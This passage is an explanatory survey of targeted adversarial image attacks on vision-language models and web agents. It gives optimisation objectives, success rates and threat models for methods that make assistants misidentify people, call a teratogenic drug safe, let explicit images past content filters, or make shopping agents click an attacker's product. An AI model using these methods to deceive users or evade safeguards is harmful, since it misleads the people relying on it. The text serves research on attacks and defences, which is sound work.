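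*Omni-Attack* (2026) therefore builds a separate target for each question. PaperNotes' *Omni-Attack* summary describes the objective. With g as a description of the real picture, t as a description of a picture in which the attacker's answer would be correct, and $S_i$ as the similarity that surrogate i assigns to a picture and a description, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{i} \big[\,S_i(x+\delta,\, g) - S_i(x+\delta,\, t)\,\big]$$

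If the question is whether a street is crowded and the attacker wants the answer "yes", t describes a street full of people, because "yes" alone gives almost no information about what the picture should look like. The attack thus turns a chosen answer into a concept, which is the kind of target that transfers.

The table gives the share of questions on which closed models switched from the right answer to the attacker's, counting only questions the model got right on the original picture. The last row covers questions that require reading text in the picture.

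| Type of question and noise budget | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.7 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, 8 levels | 71.8% | 69.8% | 65.8% | 15.5% | 13.9% |
| Multiple choice, 16 levels | 80.1% | 76.1% | 75.2% | 46.8% | 44.7% |
| Reading text, 8 levels | 25.2% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may differ on current ones. M-Attack reached only 2.8% on GPT-4.1 in the same multiple-choice test with 8 levels, so an attack that works well on whole pictures can still do poorly on single answers.

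Multiple choice also makes the target easier to hit. If the noise only confused a model, and the model guessed among three wrong options, it would pick the attacker's option a third of the time. The rates for GPT and Gemini are far above that, so the attack must be steering the answer. Claude's rates at 8 levels are low enough that lucky guesses could account for a fair part of them. Random noise, even at 16 levels, almost never produced the chosen answer on GPT-4.1 or Claude 3.7, but it also confuses models much less than optimised noise does.

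*Omni-Attack* also shows how easily experimenters can overcount successes. In one captioning example, the original picture showed a memorial plaque and the target was a freight car. The victim model described a freight car covered in graffiti, with a panel beside it giving the history of a church. Earlier evaluations would have counted this as a success because the caption mentions the target. *Omni-Attack* counts it as a failure because the caption still describes the plaque. Under this rule, older attacks scored substantially lower than their original papers reported.

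Ratings of how similar two captions are, such as those used to calculate success rates on commercial models, might also count some mixed descriptions as successes. A mixed description might be enough for an attacker who wants to plant a product's name in a reply, but not for one who wants to hide what the picture really shows.

The questions about text come closest to testing for an exact phrase, because the model has no list of options and the attack succeeds only if the model reads out the attacker's wording, such as a different shop's name on a receipt. With 16 levels of noise concentrated around the relevant words, the attack succeeded in 38.5% of cases on GPT-4o and 19.5% on Claude 3.5. When *Omni-Attack* optimised the whole picture instead, success fell to 1.5% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude 3.5.

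Wording chosen by the attacker can transfer to closed models, at least when it is short, looks like part of the image and answers the user's question. Bailey and colleagues set a much harder task, because their phrase had to replace the answer to any request, including requests unrelated to the image.

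## Must the noise be recomputed for every image and every target?

The attacks that work best on commercial models compute new noise for each photo and each target picture, so they can be criticized for the computation they require as well as for how well they transfer. *Make Anything Match Your Target* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls such attacks "computationally prohibitive or impractical in real-world settings".

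### The cost of one image

In each of 300 rounds, IAU-FOA runs five copies of the photo through five surrogates, so one photo and one target need 300 × 5 × 5 = 7,500 encoder passes. The 1,000 pairs in the main test therefore took about 7.5 million. Each pass runs forward to compute the embedding and backward to compute the gradient. The target picture also goes through the encoders, but only forward.

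Recomputing the noise for every image takes less time than it might seem. At the measured speeds of M-Attack (105 seconds per image) and FOA-Attack (245 seconds), one graphics processor (GPU) would need about 29 and 68 hours, respectively, for 1,000 images. IAU-FOA uses five copies per round where FOA-Attack uses one. If its running time grows in proportion, it would need around 20 minutes per image, or two weeks for all 1,000.

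An attacker can also settle for fewer passes. The table shows average success on six commercial models in Jia and colleagues' tests on 100 image pairs.

| Version of IAU-FOA | Encoder passes per image | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 300 rounds, one copy | 1,500 | 67.5% |
| 100 rounds, five copies | 2,500 | 69.5% |
| 300 rounds, five copies | 7,500 | 85.5% |
| 500 rounds, five copies | 12,500 | 84.5% |

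Cutting the work by two thirds or more costs 16 to 18 points of success, and going beyond 300 rounds gains nothing.

Computing times like these would hardly deter someone with a handful of photos. Even at FOA-Attack's speed, one GPU can alter about 350 photos a day, and the work is easy to split between machines because each photo is processed independently. The computing time does rule out some uses, such as altering live video. At 25 frames a second, with new noise for every frame, an attacker would need about 6,000 GPUs running at once.

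### One noise pattern for every image

Lu and colleagues try to remove the cost per image. They look for a single noise pattern for each target, which should make any photo look like that target to models the attacker has never seen. Their method appears under two names, MCRMO-Attack and TarVRoM-Attack. With n source photos $x_j$ and M surrogate encoders, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta} \; \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sum_{m=1}^{M} D\big(f_m(x_j+\delta),\, f_m(x_{tar})\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

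The only change from the per-image objective is the sum over photos, which matters because noise computed for one photo can use whatever that photo contains. In one example where the target was a cat, FOA-Attack's noise relied on shadows in the source photo. The same noise had no such effect on a different picture.

For the main test, Lu and colleagues chose 100 target pictures. They optimised the noise for each target on 20 photos and then added it to 30 others. The table gives success on the photos used in the optimisation ("seen") and on the new ones ("unseen"). The two per-image attacks computed separate noise for every seen photo.

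| Attack | GPT-4o, seen | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini-2.0, seen | Gemini-2.0, unseen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, seen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack (per image) | 91.2% | 3.4% | 80.3% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack (per image) | 93.0% | 3.3% | 85.4% | 3.1% | 18.0% | 2.6% |
| FOA-Attack adapted to many images | 66.7% | 38.0% | 61.3% | 36.8% | 13.8% | 8.7% |
| TarVRoM-Attack | 85.5% | 61.7% | 75.5% | 56.7% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

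The critics are right that per-image noise is almost useless on new photos. But simply adding up the loss over 20 photos raises the success rate on GPT-4o to 38.0%. Lu and colleagues built this adapted version themselves, and it is the baseline for their reported gains of 23.7 points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini-2.0.

The success rates look better than they should because a similarity of only 0.3 between captions counted as a success. On unseen photos, GPT-4o's captions averaged 0.27. If 61.7% of them scored above 0.3, at most about 45% could have reached 0.5, the threshold in the IAU-FOA tests. The lenient threshold also hides some of the performance lost by reusing the noise. On seen photos, TarVRoM-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was only 7.5 points below FOA-Attack's, but its average similarity was 0.39, compared with 0.57 for FOA-Attack.

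Oddly, on Claude the shared noise beat both per-image attacks, even on the photos those attacks had been tuned to. Perhaps having to work on 20 photos at once keeps the noise from fitting the surrogates too closely, though all the rates on Claude are low.

Using more source photos made the noise work better on new photos, but success on the source photos was lower with ten or twenty than with two or five. With two source photos, the success rate on GPT-4o was 95% on those photos and 9% on new ones. The rates were 98% and 27% with five, 87% and 42% with ten, and 85.5% and 61.7% with twenty. Success on new photos was still rising at twenty, the largest number tested.

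### What made the shared noise work

M-Attack and FOA-Attack compare a random crop of the photo with a random crop of the target in every round. With a pool of photos, the choice of photo is also random, and the gradient varies so much between rounds that the optimisation makes little progress. Lu and colleagues instead average over five crops of the target, four random and one centred where the surrogate's attention is highest. Averaging over m independent crops leaves the expected gradient unchanged and divides the gradient's variance by m.

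Another change gives each patch of a photo its own weight in the loss. Patches that already resemble some part of the target get a large weight, while the others get a small one and have to stay close to their original features. On GPT-4o, the five crops raised success on unseen photos from 38.0% to 51.0%, and adding the patch weights raised it only to 52.0%. On Claude, the weights lowered success slightly.

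The remaining 10 points came from a learned starting point. Attacks of this kind usually start from zero noise. Lu and colleagues first take 16 targets, run a few rounds on each from a common start $\delta_0$, and move the start some way towards the average of the 16 results:

$$\delta_0 \leftarrow \delta_0 + \eta\Big(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{b=1}^{16} \delta_b - \delta_0\Big)$$

After 125 repetitions with fresh samples of targets, $\delta_0$ contains what the solutions have in common, and computing the noise for a new target takes less work.

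| Start and number of rounds | GPT-4o, unseen | Gemini-2.0, unseen | Claude Sonnet 4.5, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero, 50 rounds | 25.0% | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Zero, 300 rounds | 52.0% | 49.0% | 10.0% |
| Learned, 50 rounds | 54.7% | 49.0% | 11.8% |
| Learned, 300 rounds | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.0% |

Fifty rounds from the learned starting point work as well as 300 from zero, but each round involves far more updates than a round of a per-image attack. In the published algorithm, one round updates the noise 100 times, once for each combination of 20 photos and five target crops. A run of 300 rounds therefore makes 30,000 updates, as many as FOA-Attack makes for 100 photos. If each update takes about the same computing, shared noise saves computing only if an attacker wants to push more than 100 photos towards the same target.

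With the learned start and 50 rounds, the break-even point falls to about 17 photos. That figure excludes learning the start, which takes 125 × 16 × 5 rounds, or a million updates. The learned start saves 25,000 updates per target, so it takes 40 targets to make up for those million. Someone with one target would do better to start from zero, unless someone else has already published a good starting point.

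### Generators that accept a new target

Noise shared across images still has to be computed once per target. A generator, meaning a network trained to produce the noise, can avoid that repeated computation. The generators of Naseer and colleagues needed no new optimisation for a new photo, but each could aim at only one target. Later generators took the target as a second input, usually as a class label, but could not aim at classes missing from their training.

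Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025), in *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, replace the label with a picture. Their generator, CD-MTA, encodes the photo and the target picture, mixes the target's features into the photo's at matching positions, and turns the result into noise. If x′ is the altered photo, $f_l$ an intermediate layer of the surrogate and E the generator's own encoder, training minimises

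$$L = 10\,\big[1-\cos(f_l(x'),\, f_l(x_{tar}))\big] + \big[1-\cos(E(x'),\, E(x_{tar}))\big]$$

Neither term contains a class. Without the first term the attack fails almost completely, while the second mainly helps on unfamiliar designs.

Gonçalves and colleagues trained the generator on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as targets. The table compares it with two earlier generators, GAKer and CGNC, that also accept new targets in principle. GAKer takes the target as a picture, and CGNC takes it as text. All three used ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

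| Victim | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.7% | 23.1% | 56.9% |
| VGG-19 | 1.8% | 26.0% | 33.4% |
| ViT | 0.3% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 0.4% | 5.9% | 7.0% |

The older generators had partly memorised the 200 classes they were trained on. When their noise caused an error, the victim model predicted one of those classes about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for random noise and for CD-MTA.

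The 800 classes were new to the generator but not to its surrogate, which had been trained on ImageNet. A harder test used classifiers of birds, cars and aircraft, trained on datasets the attacker had never used. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, CD-MTA made these classifiers output the chosen species or model in 8% to 21% of cases, while the older generators stayed below 2%. Chance explains very little of that, because these datasets have around 100 to 200 classes each. On datasets with ten classes, CD-MTA reached 12% on CIFAR-10, 7% on STL-10 and 19% on SVHN. Chance may explain most of these results, since a classifier that gave the same answer for every image would match the target 10% of the time.

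Training took 72.5 hours on one GTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, compared with 205 hours for GAKer and 277 for CGNC. The logit attack of Zhao and colleagues needs about three seconds per image, so it could alter some 87,000 images in 72.5 hours. The hardware differs, but a number that large suggests that few people attacking classifiers would train a generator to save time. A generator doesn't offer higher success either. On ViT, the per-image attack L2T reached 41.5% success with the same type of surrogate, though on different images and targets.

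### AnyAttack and borrowed training

The best-known noise generator for vision-language models is *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024). It uses CLIP to turn the target picture into an embedding, and a decoder network turns the embedding into noise. The photo that will carry the noise is not an input, so a given target produces the same noise for every photo. Neither a new photo nor a new target requires new optimisation. Accordingly, AnyAttack did about as well on unseen photos as on seen ones in Lu and colleagues' tests (6.1% and 6.2% on GPT-4o).

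Training needs no labels. The decoder makes noise for each picture in a batch, and the software adds that noise to other, unrelated pictures. The altered picture's embedding $z_i^{adv}$ should then match $z_i$, the embedding of the picture from which the noise came, better than any other altered picture in the batch does:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i \cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau)}$$

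Here τ sets how heavily the loss penalises near misses. Each noise pattern is added to five different pictures, which makes the decoder less likely to depend on any single picture.

Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder for 520,000 steps on three A100s, with 600 pictures per GPU in each step. The decoder therefore processed over 900 million pictures, equivalent to more than two passes through a collection of 400 million. They then adapted it to smaller datasets with two more surrogates. Training takes a lot of compute, but only the first user has to do it. Liu and Lao, who used the ready-made network, describe processing each new photo as "essentially free". The target has to be a picture, since AnyAttack has no built-in way to encode a particular phrase.

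It is unclear how well this works. Zhang and colleagues report success on 38 of 100 targets with GPT-4o mini and 31 of 100 with Gemini 1.5 Flash, compared with 28 and 5 for the best per-image attack in their comparison. But they showed the victim model the target's caption and asked how relevant it was to the altered picture, and they counted "partially relevant" as a success. This is a much easier test than getting the model to write the caption unprompted.

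Later captioning tests disagree. On GPT-4o, with a threshold of 0.3, Li and colleagues measured a success rate of 41.9%, while Lu and colleagues measured about 6%. A gap this wide suggests that the two teams ran the attack differently. The IAU-FOA comparison showed that AnyAttack almost never succeeds on newer commercial models.

### How much success does reuse cost?

Lu and colleagues report success rates on GPT-4o for three attacks, all scored by the same rule. FOA-Attack, which computes new noise for every photo and target, succeeded 93.0% of the time. TarVRoM-Attack, which computes new noise only for each target, succeeded 61.7% of the time on unseen photos. AnyAttack, which uses a generator instead of recomputing the noise for each photo or target, succeeded 6.1% of the time.

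The first drop in success is a fair measure of how much reusing noise across photos lowers success, because TarVRoM-Attack follows FOA-Attack's settings and builds on its loss. The second drop is not a fair comparison, because AnyAttack is older and relies mainly on one small CLIP encoder, and per-image attacks with weak surrogates also did badly on commercial models. A generator trained on 2026 surrogates might close much of the gap. CD-MTA's results suggest that aiming at new targets is possible in principle, but Gonçalves and colleagues tested it only on classifiers.

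An attacker does not have to recompute the noise for every image. Reusing it across photos lowers the success rate, but recomputing it takes only a few minutes per photo. Recomputing for every target is harder to avoid, since the one method here that avoids it does poorly on current commercial models. This is the smaller burden, though, because an attacker with one purpose has only one target, and if they also have only one image, they compute the noise just once. The computation becomes prohibitive for someone who needs a high success rate on a large stream of different pictures, especially in real time.

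## Under which threat models is optimising for one target reasonable?

An attacker can compute noise for one photo and one target in minutes. Whether this is worth doing depends on the threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. A seller whose listing stays online for months is in a very different position from someone who must fool an unfamiliar camera on the first try. Seven conditions explain most of the difference.

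| Condition | Favours optimising for one target | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the input? | The attacker supplies the picture | A user or a camera supplies it |
| Does the attacker know the target in advance? | Yes, one fixed goal such as "leather" | No, the useful wrong answer depends on events |
| How much time is there? | Minutes or more per picture | A fraction of a second |
| What can the attacker inspect? | The victim's weights, those of the model it grew out of, or those of one component | Nothing, not even which model it is |
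| Can the attacker test first? | Yes, through a public interface or a private account | No, the first try is the real one |
| Who writes the prompt? | The attacker, or users with predictable questions | Users whose questions vary widely |
| What does a failed try cost? | A little computing time | Arrest, exposure or the only opportunity |

A strength in one row can make up for a weakness in another. For example, an attacker who cannot see the victim model's weights may still be able to test images on the model.

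The last row determines how high the success rate has to be. If a success is worth G, a failure costs C and the chance of success is p, an attempt pays off on average when

$$pG > (1-p)\,C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

The traveller in Katzir and Elovici's example would turn down an 80% chance of getting past face recognition, so he or she must think failure is more than four times as bad as success is good. A seller who loses a hundredth of the possible gain with each failed upload needs only a 1% chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile.

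### Showing people one picture and the model another

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) describes an attacker whom most of these conditions favour. People ask assistants to check photos on social media or to compare products, and they assume that the assistant sees the same picture they do. Adversarial noise can make it see a different one. The assistant then answers based on what it sees, and readers take the attacker's falsehood for the assistant's own judgement. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not help, because it breaks no rule and follows no hidden instruction.

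The set-up involves a model, an adversary who controls the picture, and an observer who reads the exchange. An attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the adversary's aim and the observer finds the exchange unremarkable. Zhang and colleagues call the second requirement the observer constraint, and its content depends on the case. A news photo must look ordinary to readers, while a product photo must look like a routine upload to anyone who later investigates a complaint. With content filters the constraint is reversed, because people must still recognise the forbidden content that the filter misses.

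One way to plan an attack is to imagine a "perception oracle", an attacker with perfect control over what the model perceives. The oracle can show the observer one picture and the model any other. If no picture would lead an honest model to the answer the attacker wants, noise cannot do so either, so the oracle is an upper bound on what attacks of this kind can achieve.

Even in the oracle case, no picture will make a model with access to current news answer the question "who died today?" with the name of a living person. An attacker who also writes the prompt can avoid this limit. In one demonstration, an image showed readers a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, but Grok perceived it as a photo of Elon Musk. Asked who it was, Grok answered "Elon Musk". This was true of the picture it perceived, but readers would take it as confirmation of the rumour. When the prompt mentioned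 a death, however, Grok rejected the story because nothing corroborated it.

By the same reasoning, the oracle cannot make a model append an unrelated web address to every answer, because no picture makes that an honest reply. This threat model therefore excludes most of the exact-phrase targets that transfer badly. The attacker can still choose a target concept, and attacks of that kind transfer fairly well.

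### Results on six assistants

Zhang and colleagues had no access to the weights of the commercial models, so they computed the noise on public CLIP encoders. They used essentially a 2016 method because they wanted to find out how much the simplest attack could do. In most tests, the noise could change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, half of what many other studies allow.

One test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001, altered so that their embeddings moved towards the idea of fake news. Six models were then each asked five times whether each photo was authentic.

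| Model | Answers declaring the event fake |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |

These rates are hard to interpret because a model might also label a photo fake after detecting the noise. In a separate demonstration, three assistants correctly identified the manipulated picture in a pair when asked directly.

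A less ambiguous example is a medical attack that altered a photo of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that models would take it for a prenatal supplement. Five of the six assistants said the drug was safe during pregnancy in all five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The attack needed a budget of 32 levels because the packaging had prominent text.

In the test with ten public figures, four assistants named the intended person in 22% to 54% of cases when the budget was 8 levels. At 16 levels, the range rose to 56% to 78%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro going from 22% to 72%. At 4 levels, the attack almost never worked. Success also depended on the pair of people. Attempts to get a man identified as another man succeeded 52% of the time on average, compared with 23% for attempts to get a man identified as a woman. Ten people are too few to say much about gender,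 but an attacker who can choose the photo can evidently choose an easier one.

The attacks succeeded most often against content filters. Three image generators refused all ten explicit pictures in their original form. After the researchers altered the pictures, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of them, depending on the generator and the target. Two other tests covered rules that restrict edits to pictures of women and of public figures. Requests that always failed without noise succeeded in 81% and 86% of cases when noise was added.

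The abstract summarises the identity and filter tests as "22–100% across six models". This range combines four assistants in one test with three image generators in the other. The identity test has the narrower target, because only one name counts as a success, while a picture can get past a filter by passing for anything harmless. The 100% is therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker gets one specific answer.

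Several product tests were closer to the seller's situation. All the assistants preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one, but they all recommended the $50 watch after the researchers altered its photo to resemble a $10,000 Rolex. In another test, the researchers replaced one product photo on a page of Amazon search results with an altered picture of a watch made of candy. ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, read the page and recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than its competitors. These are single demonstrations, without a success rate over many products.

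Text was the main obstacle to the attack. Altering only the photo in a screenshot of a news article failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked, unless the question directed the model to the article's text. Long answers can expose the attack. For example, Grok recommended a pair of worn-out shoes and named the famous brand it had mistaken them for, which the user could see was wrong. An attacker who controls the prompt can reduce this risk by asking for a short answer.

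Optimising for one target is clearly reasonable when many people will see the picture. The attacker picks the photo, the target and often the question, and has time to prepare. At FOA-Attack's speed, preparing the picture for a post with 10,000 readers takes about 0.02 seconds of computing per reader. The attack can succeed without deceiving all of them, since a seller profits if some shoppers follow the bad advice, and a rumour spreads if some readers repeat it.

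The case is similar when an attacker has one valuable target and a long time to prepare. Someone who wants to discredit one politician with one photo can try many versions and publish only the one that works. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test versions through a model's public interface or a private social media account, so they regard their measured rates as lower bounds.

### How much do extra attempts help?

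If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

IAU-FOA's average success rate on the five newest commercial models was 66.7%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.333², or 0.89, after two attempts and 0.96 after three. Liu and Lao's method produced the exact target phrase in 0.03% of pairs. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 0.26 after a thousand attempts and reaches one half after about 2,300. A few retries therefore make a good attack on a concept almost certain to work, but they do little for a very poor attack on an exact phrase.

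Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose that two thirds of altered pictures fool the victim every time and the other third never do. The average rate is still 0.667, but an attacker who keeps submitting the same picture never gets beyond 0.667. More generally, if each picture has its own chance $p_i$, the chance of at least one success in k submissions of a randomly chosen picture is

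$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[(1-p_i)^k\big] \;\le\; 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p_i]\big)^k$$

For k greater than 1, the two sides are equal only if all pictures have the same chance. Models also differ in this way, which Liu and Lao's 0.03% doesn't show. The noise never changed BLIP-2's replies, so a thousand attempts on that model would probably have achieved nothing.

The repeated queries by Zhang and colleagues include examples of both patterns. In the medical example, each assistant gave the same verdict all five times. The same happened with an altered article about a drug arrest. Grok and Qwen named Elon Musk as the suspect in all five attempts and Gemini and Llama never did, so asking again would not have helped the attacker.

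The results for the historical photographs were different. Claude called the event fake in 37.5% of its answers. If each photo had either always worked or never worked, three of the eight would have fooled it. If all answers had been independent, each photo would have had a 1 − 0.625⁵, or 0.90, chance of fooling Claude at least once in five attempts, so about seven of the eight would have done so. In fact, at least seven did. With the noise added, Claude's answer to the same photo apparently varied by chance, so repeated attempts made a difference.

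An attacker whose picture fails every time has to change the attack itself, such as the source photo, the target picture or the surrogate models, rather than resubmit the same picture later. This makes failures less correlated, but not independent. All the versions may still rely on the same few public encoders, and if the victim model represents the target concept differently from those encoders, the versions will tend to fail together.

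Private testing is also useful only if the live system behaves like the one tested. A platform may shrink the image, add its own instructions or switch models between the test and the attack.

### Web agents and their components

An agent that browses on a user's behalf sees pictures uploaded by strangers, so a seller can attack it without contacting the user. Wu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, built 200 targeted tasks on copies of a classifieds site, a forum and a shop. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site who can alter one of their own pictures by up to 16 brightness levels. The picture takes up less than 5% of the page.

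Some attacks aimed to make the agent get a fact about a product wrong, such as its colour or price. The others aimed to make it do something the user had not asked for, such as leave a positive comment. A script checked the final state of the site or the agent's answer. The researchers used only tasks that an agent had completed without an attack, and they started each one on the page with the altered picture. The rates therefore apply only when the agent reaches that page.

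Success depended heavily on which component the attacker could inspect. Some agents use a captioner, a small open model that describes each picture in words for the main model. With access to the captioner's weights, Wu and colleagues got the attacker's text into 92% of captions. An agent based on GPT-4o then carried out the attacker's goal in 31% of tasks, and one based on the older GPT-4V did so in 67%, the paper's headline figure. The attacker didn't need the weights of either GPT model, because the captioner passed the attacker's text on to the GPT model.

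Without an open captioner, the attacker had to rely on CLIP surrogates. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them contained the attacker's content and 19% of the attacks succeeded. When the agent used no captions, 10% succeeded. In a simplified test, the same method succeeded 13% of the time when the picture was small and other text described it correctly, but 55% of the time when the picture was large and had no such text.

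Wu and colleagues also tested two components meant to improve an agent's decisions. An evaluator reviews the finished attempt and can order a second one. A value function scores several possible actions before the agent takes one. The researchers attacked each component by giving it captions from the compromised captioner.

| Agent | Main model attacked | Added component attacked | Both attacked |
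|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 31% | – | – |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 8% | 36% |
| With a value function | 26% | 8% | 38% |

A component that received only clean captions blocked some attacks, but one that received the attacker's captions approved harmful actions and rejected some proper ones, which made the agent easier to attack than with no extra component. Having GPT-4o recaption every picture as a check reduced the captioner attack's success rate to near zero. But this check requires many more calls to the model, and the CLIP attack can target the new captions too.

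The attacked models all date from 2023 and 2024, and at least the CLIP attack has failed on newer ones. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (Seip and Hein, 2026) tested it on four newer open models in a mock shop where the agent chose one of five products. The agents chose the attacker's product 19.7% of the time with the attack and 20.7% without it.

### A narrow goal without a fixed output

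Optimising for a specific output is also a problem for a seller who wants a shopping agent to click on their product, because the output that produces that click changes from page to page. An agent may refer to products by number, and if the seller's product moves from number 3 to number 7, noise tuned to "click 3" would promote a competitor.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* avoids the problem by assuming that the seller knows the page layout, so it describes its set-up as a controlled benchmark rather than a claim about live shops.

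*Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* describes a more flexible attack called WebMirage. In every round, it rearranges the page, fills the other places with different products, and updates the target to match the current number of the attacker's product. The software that runs the agent discards the model's explanation and keeps only the command, so WebMirage optimises only the parts of the reply that can affect the command. This reduces the number of target tokens by 87%.

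WebMirage made agents click on the attacker's product in 91.9% of cases on page layouts used during its optimisation. An earlier attack with one fixed command succeeded in 17.4%. When the researchers followed one agent's tasks to the end, 90.0% of attacks produced the click and 86.9% led to a completed purchase or booking. Success was lowest on home services sites, where the pictures were smaller, which is consistent with the effect of picture size that Wu and colleagues had found.

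Seip and Hein dispense with a target output altogether. A model draws on some parts of its input more than others when it writes each word, and numbers called attention scores record how much. If A(P) is the attention on the seller's own picture and A(V) the attention on the whole page, their attack PRAC solves roughly

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{position, rivals}} \left[\log \frac{A(P)}{A(V)}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

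The average covers all the places where the picture might appear and random sets of rival products. With a budget of 8 levels, agents chose the attacker's product 83.7% of the time. The rate was 61.1% when the attack optimised directly for the reasoning that would lead to the product, and 35.5% when the picture had "Choose this product" written across it. On a booking site with eight listings, the rate was 50.5% with PRAC and 11.2% without an attack.

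Both attacks need the weights of a model, so their success depends heavily on which model the victim was built from. Companies build agents by further training open models, and Seip and Hein tested PRAC on four models trained this way. On three of them, its success rate stayed within 2.6 points of the rate on the original model. On the fourth, Cosmos-Reason2, it fell from 94% to 58% with one type of prompt and from 81% to 35% with another. A single image optimised on three open models at once also worked on models derived from them. But on two closed models, Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4-nano, the image's success rate was within a few points of the rate without an attack.

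Optimising for a narrow goal is therefore reasonable when the victim is an open-weight model or a model closely derived from one, even if the page is partly unpredictable. The seller does not know the product's position or its rivals, but can sample both in advance and check on a local copy of the model whether the picture works before uploading it. The same picture is nearly useless against a closed agent.

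*Cross-Modal Content Optimization for Steering Web Agent Preferences* (2025) assumes a seller who sees only an agent's final responses and can alter both the product's picture and its description. This is closer to what sellers on a real marketplace can do, since they also write the descriptions.

### Does access to the weights guarantee success?

*Adversarial attacks against Modern Vision-Language Models* (Paredes La Torre, 2026) compared two open models in a mock shop, with 630 trials per condition and a perturbation budget of 16 levels. Of the three attacks, two used the victim model's own weights and the third used four CLIP surrogates.

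| Attack | Correct purchases, LLaVA-1.5 | Correct purchases, Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Basic iterative method (victim's weights) | 47.4% | 93.5% |
| Projected gradient descent (victim's weights) | 46.2% | 92.3% |
| CLIP surrogates | 33.1% | 84.5% |

The paper defines attack success as a purchase of the attacker's chosen product and reports success rates of up to 66.9% on LLaVA and 15.5% on Qwen. But these rates are 100% minus the share of correct purchases, so they count every wrong or missing purchase, including the 9.8% and 1.7% that occurred without any attack. The strongest attack lowered the share of correct purchases by 57 points for LLaVA and 14 for Qwen. That attack also had no chosen target, since it only pushed the picture's embedding away from the original. The study therefore shows how easily these agents make mistakes, but provides little evidence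 that an attacker can control what they buy.

The surrogate attack also did better than the two white-box attacks on both models, even though an attacker with the victim's weights should do at least as well as one without them. This suggests that the white-box attacks were far from the best possible, and that Qwen's apparent resistance to them may not hold against a stronger one.

### Measuring the worst case

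White-box access is easiest to justify when defenders attack their own model. A company doing this has the weights, chooses the target, can take weeks and loses nothing when an attempt fails. It has good reason to test specific outcomes, because an overall error rate does not show how often an agent can be made to send a payment or delete a file. WebMirage justifies assuming full access to an open agent on the grounds that this shows how much damage a capable attacker could do.

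Such a test is meant to find an upper limit on what attackers can achieve. If the strongest available attack fails with full access, an outsider with less access will probably fail too. This inference is only as good as the attack, as the results on Qwen illustrate. A later analysis of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that seven worked by obscuring the gradients that attackers follow rather than making the model robust. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that weak evaluations have often held the field back.

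Defenders therefore also need to assume that the attacker knows about the defence. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) covers methods for cleaning pictures before an agent uses them. It distinguishes a grey-box attacker, who knows the model and the task but not the defence, from an adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and optimises the noise to survive the cleaning. Similarly, Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression greatly reduced PRAC's success, but that including compression in the optimisation recovered much of the loss.

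A high white-box success rate does not show that attackers without access to the model's weights would succeed as often. PRAC's 83.7% is a realistic estimate for an agent that runs one of the open models directly. A company that has adapted one of those models can treat the figure as a useful warning, but it is almost irrelevant to a user of Gemini.

### Live inputs and single attempts

Optimising for one target makes little sense when the attacker cannot know the input in advance. The seller of the backpack can prepare for the limited number of positions on the page, but someone who wants a security camera to mistake every passer-by for the same person cannot prepare for each face, coat and angle. Noise tuned to one photo almost never works on others, and recomputing it takes minutes. Lu and colleagues' shared noise would be the better choice, but it would still have to reach the camera's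 image without distortion.

Conditions are just as unfavourable when the attacker does not know the victim model and has only one attempt. Suppose an attacker wants an assistant to mistake one public figure for another, but does not know which of the six assistants the user has. Four of them named the intended person 40% of the time on average, and GPT-5.4 and Claude refused to identify anyone in that test. If all six are equally likely, the chance of success is about 27%. By the earlier inequality, the attempt is worthwhile only if the attacker's loss from a failure is less than about 37% of the gain from a success. The attacker cannot improve the odds by retrying, because there is only one attempt, or by testing beforehand, because the model is unknown. The odds would be far worse for an exact phrase that must appear whatever the user asks.

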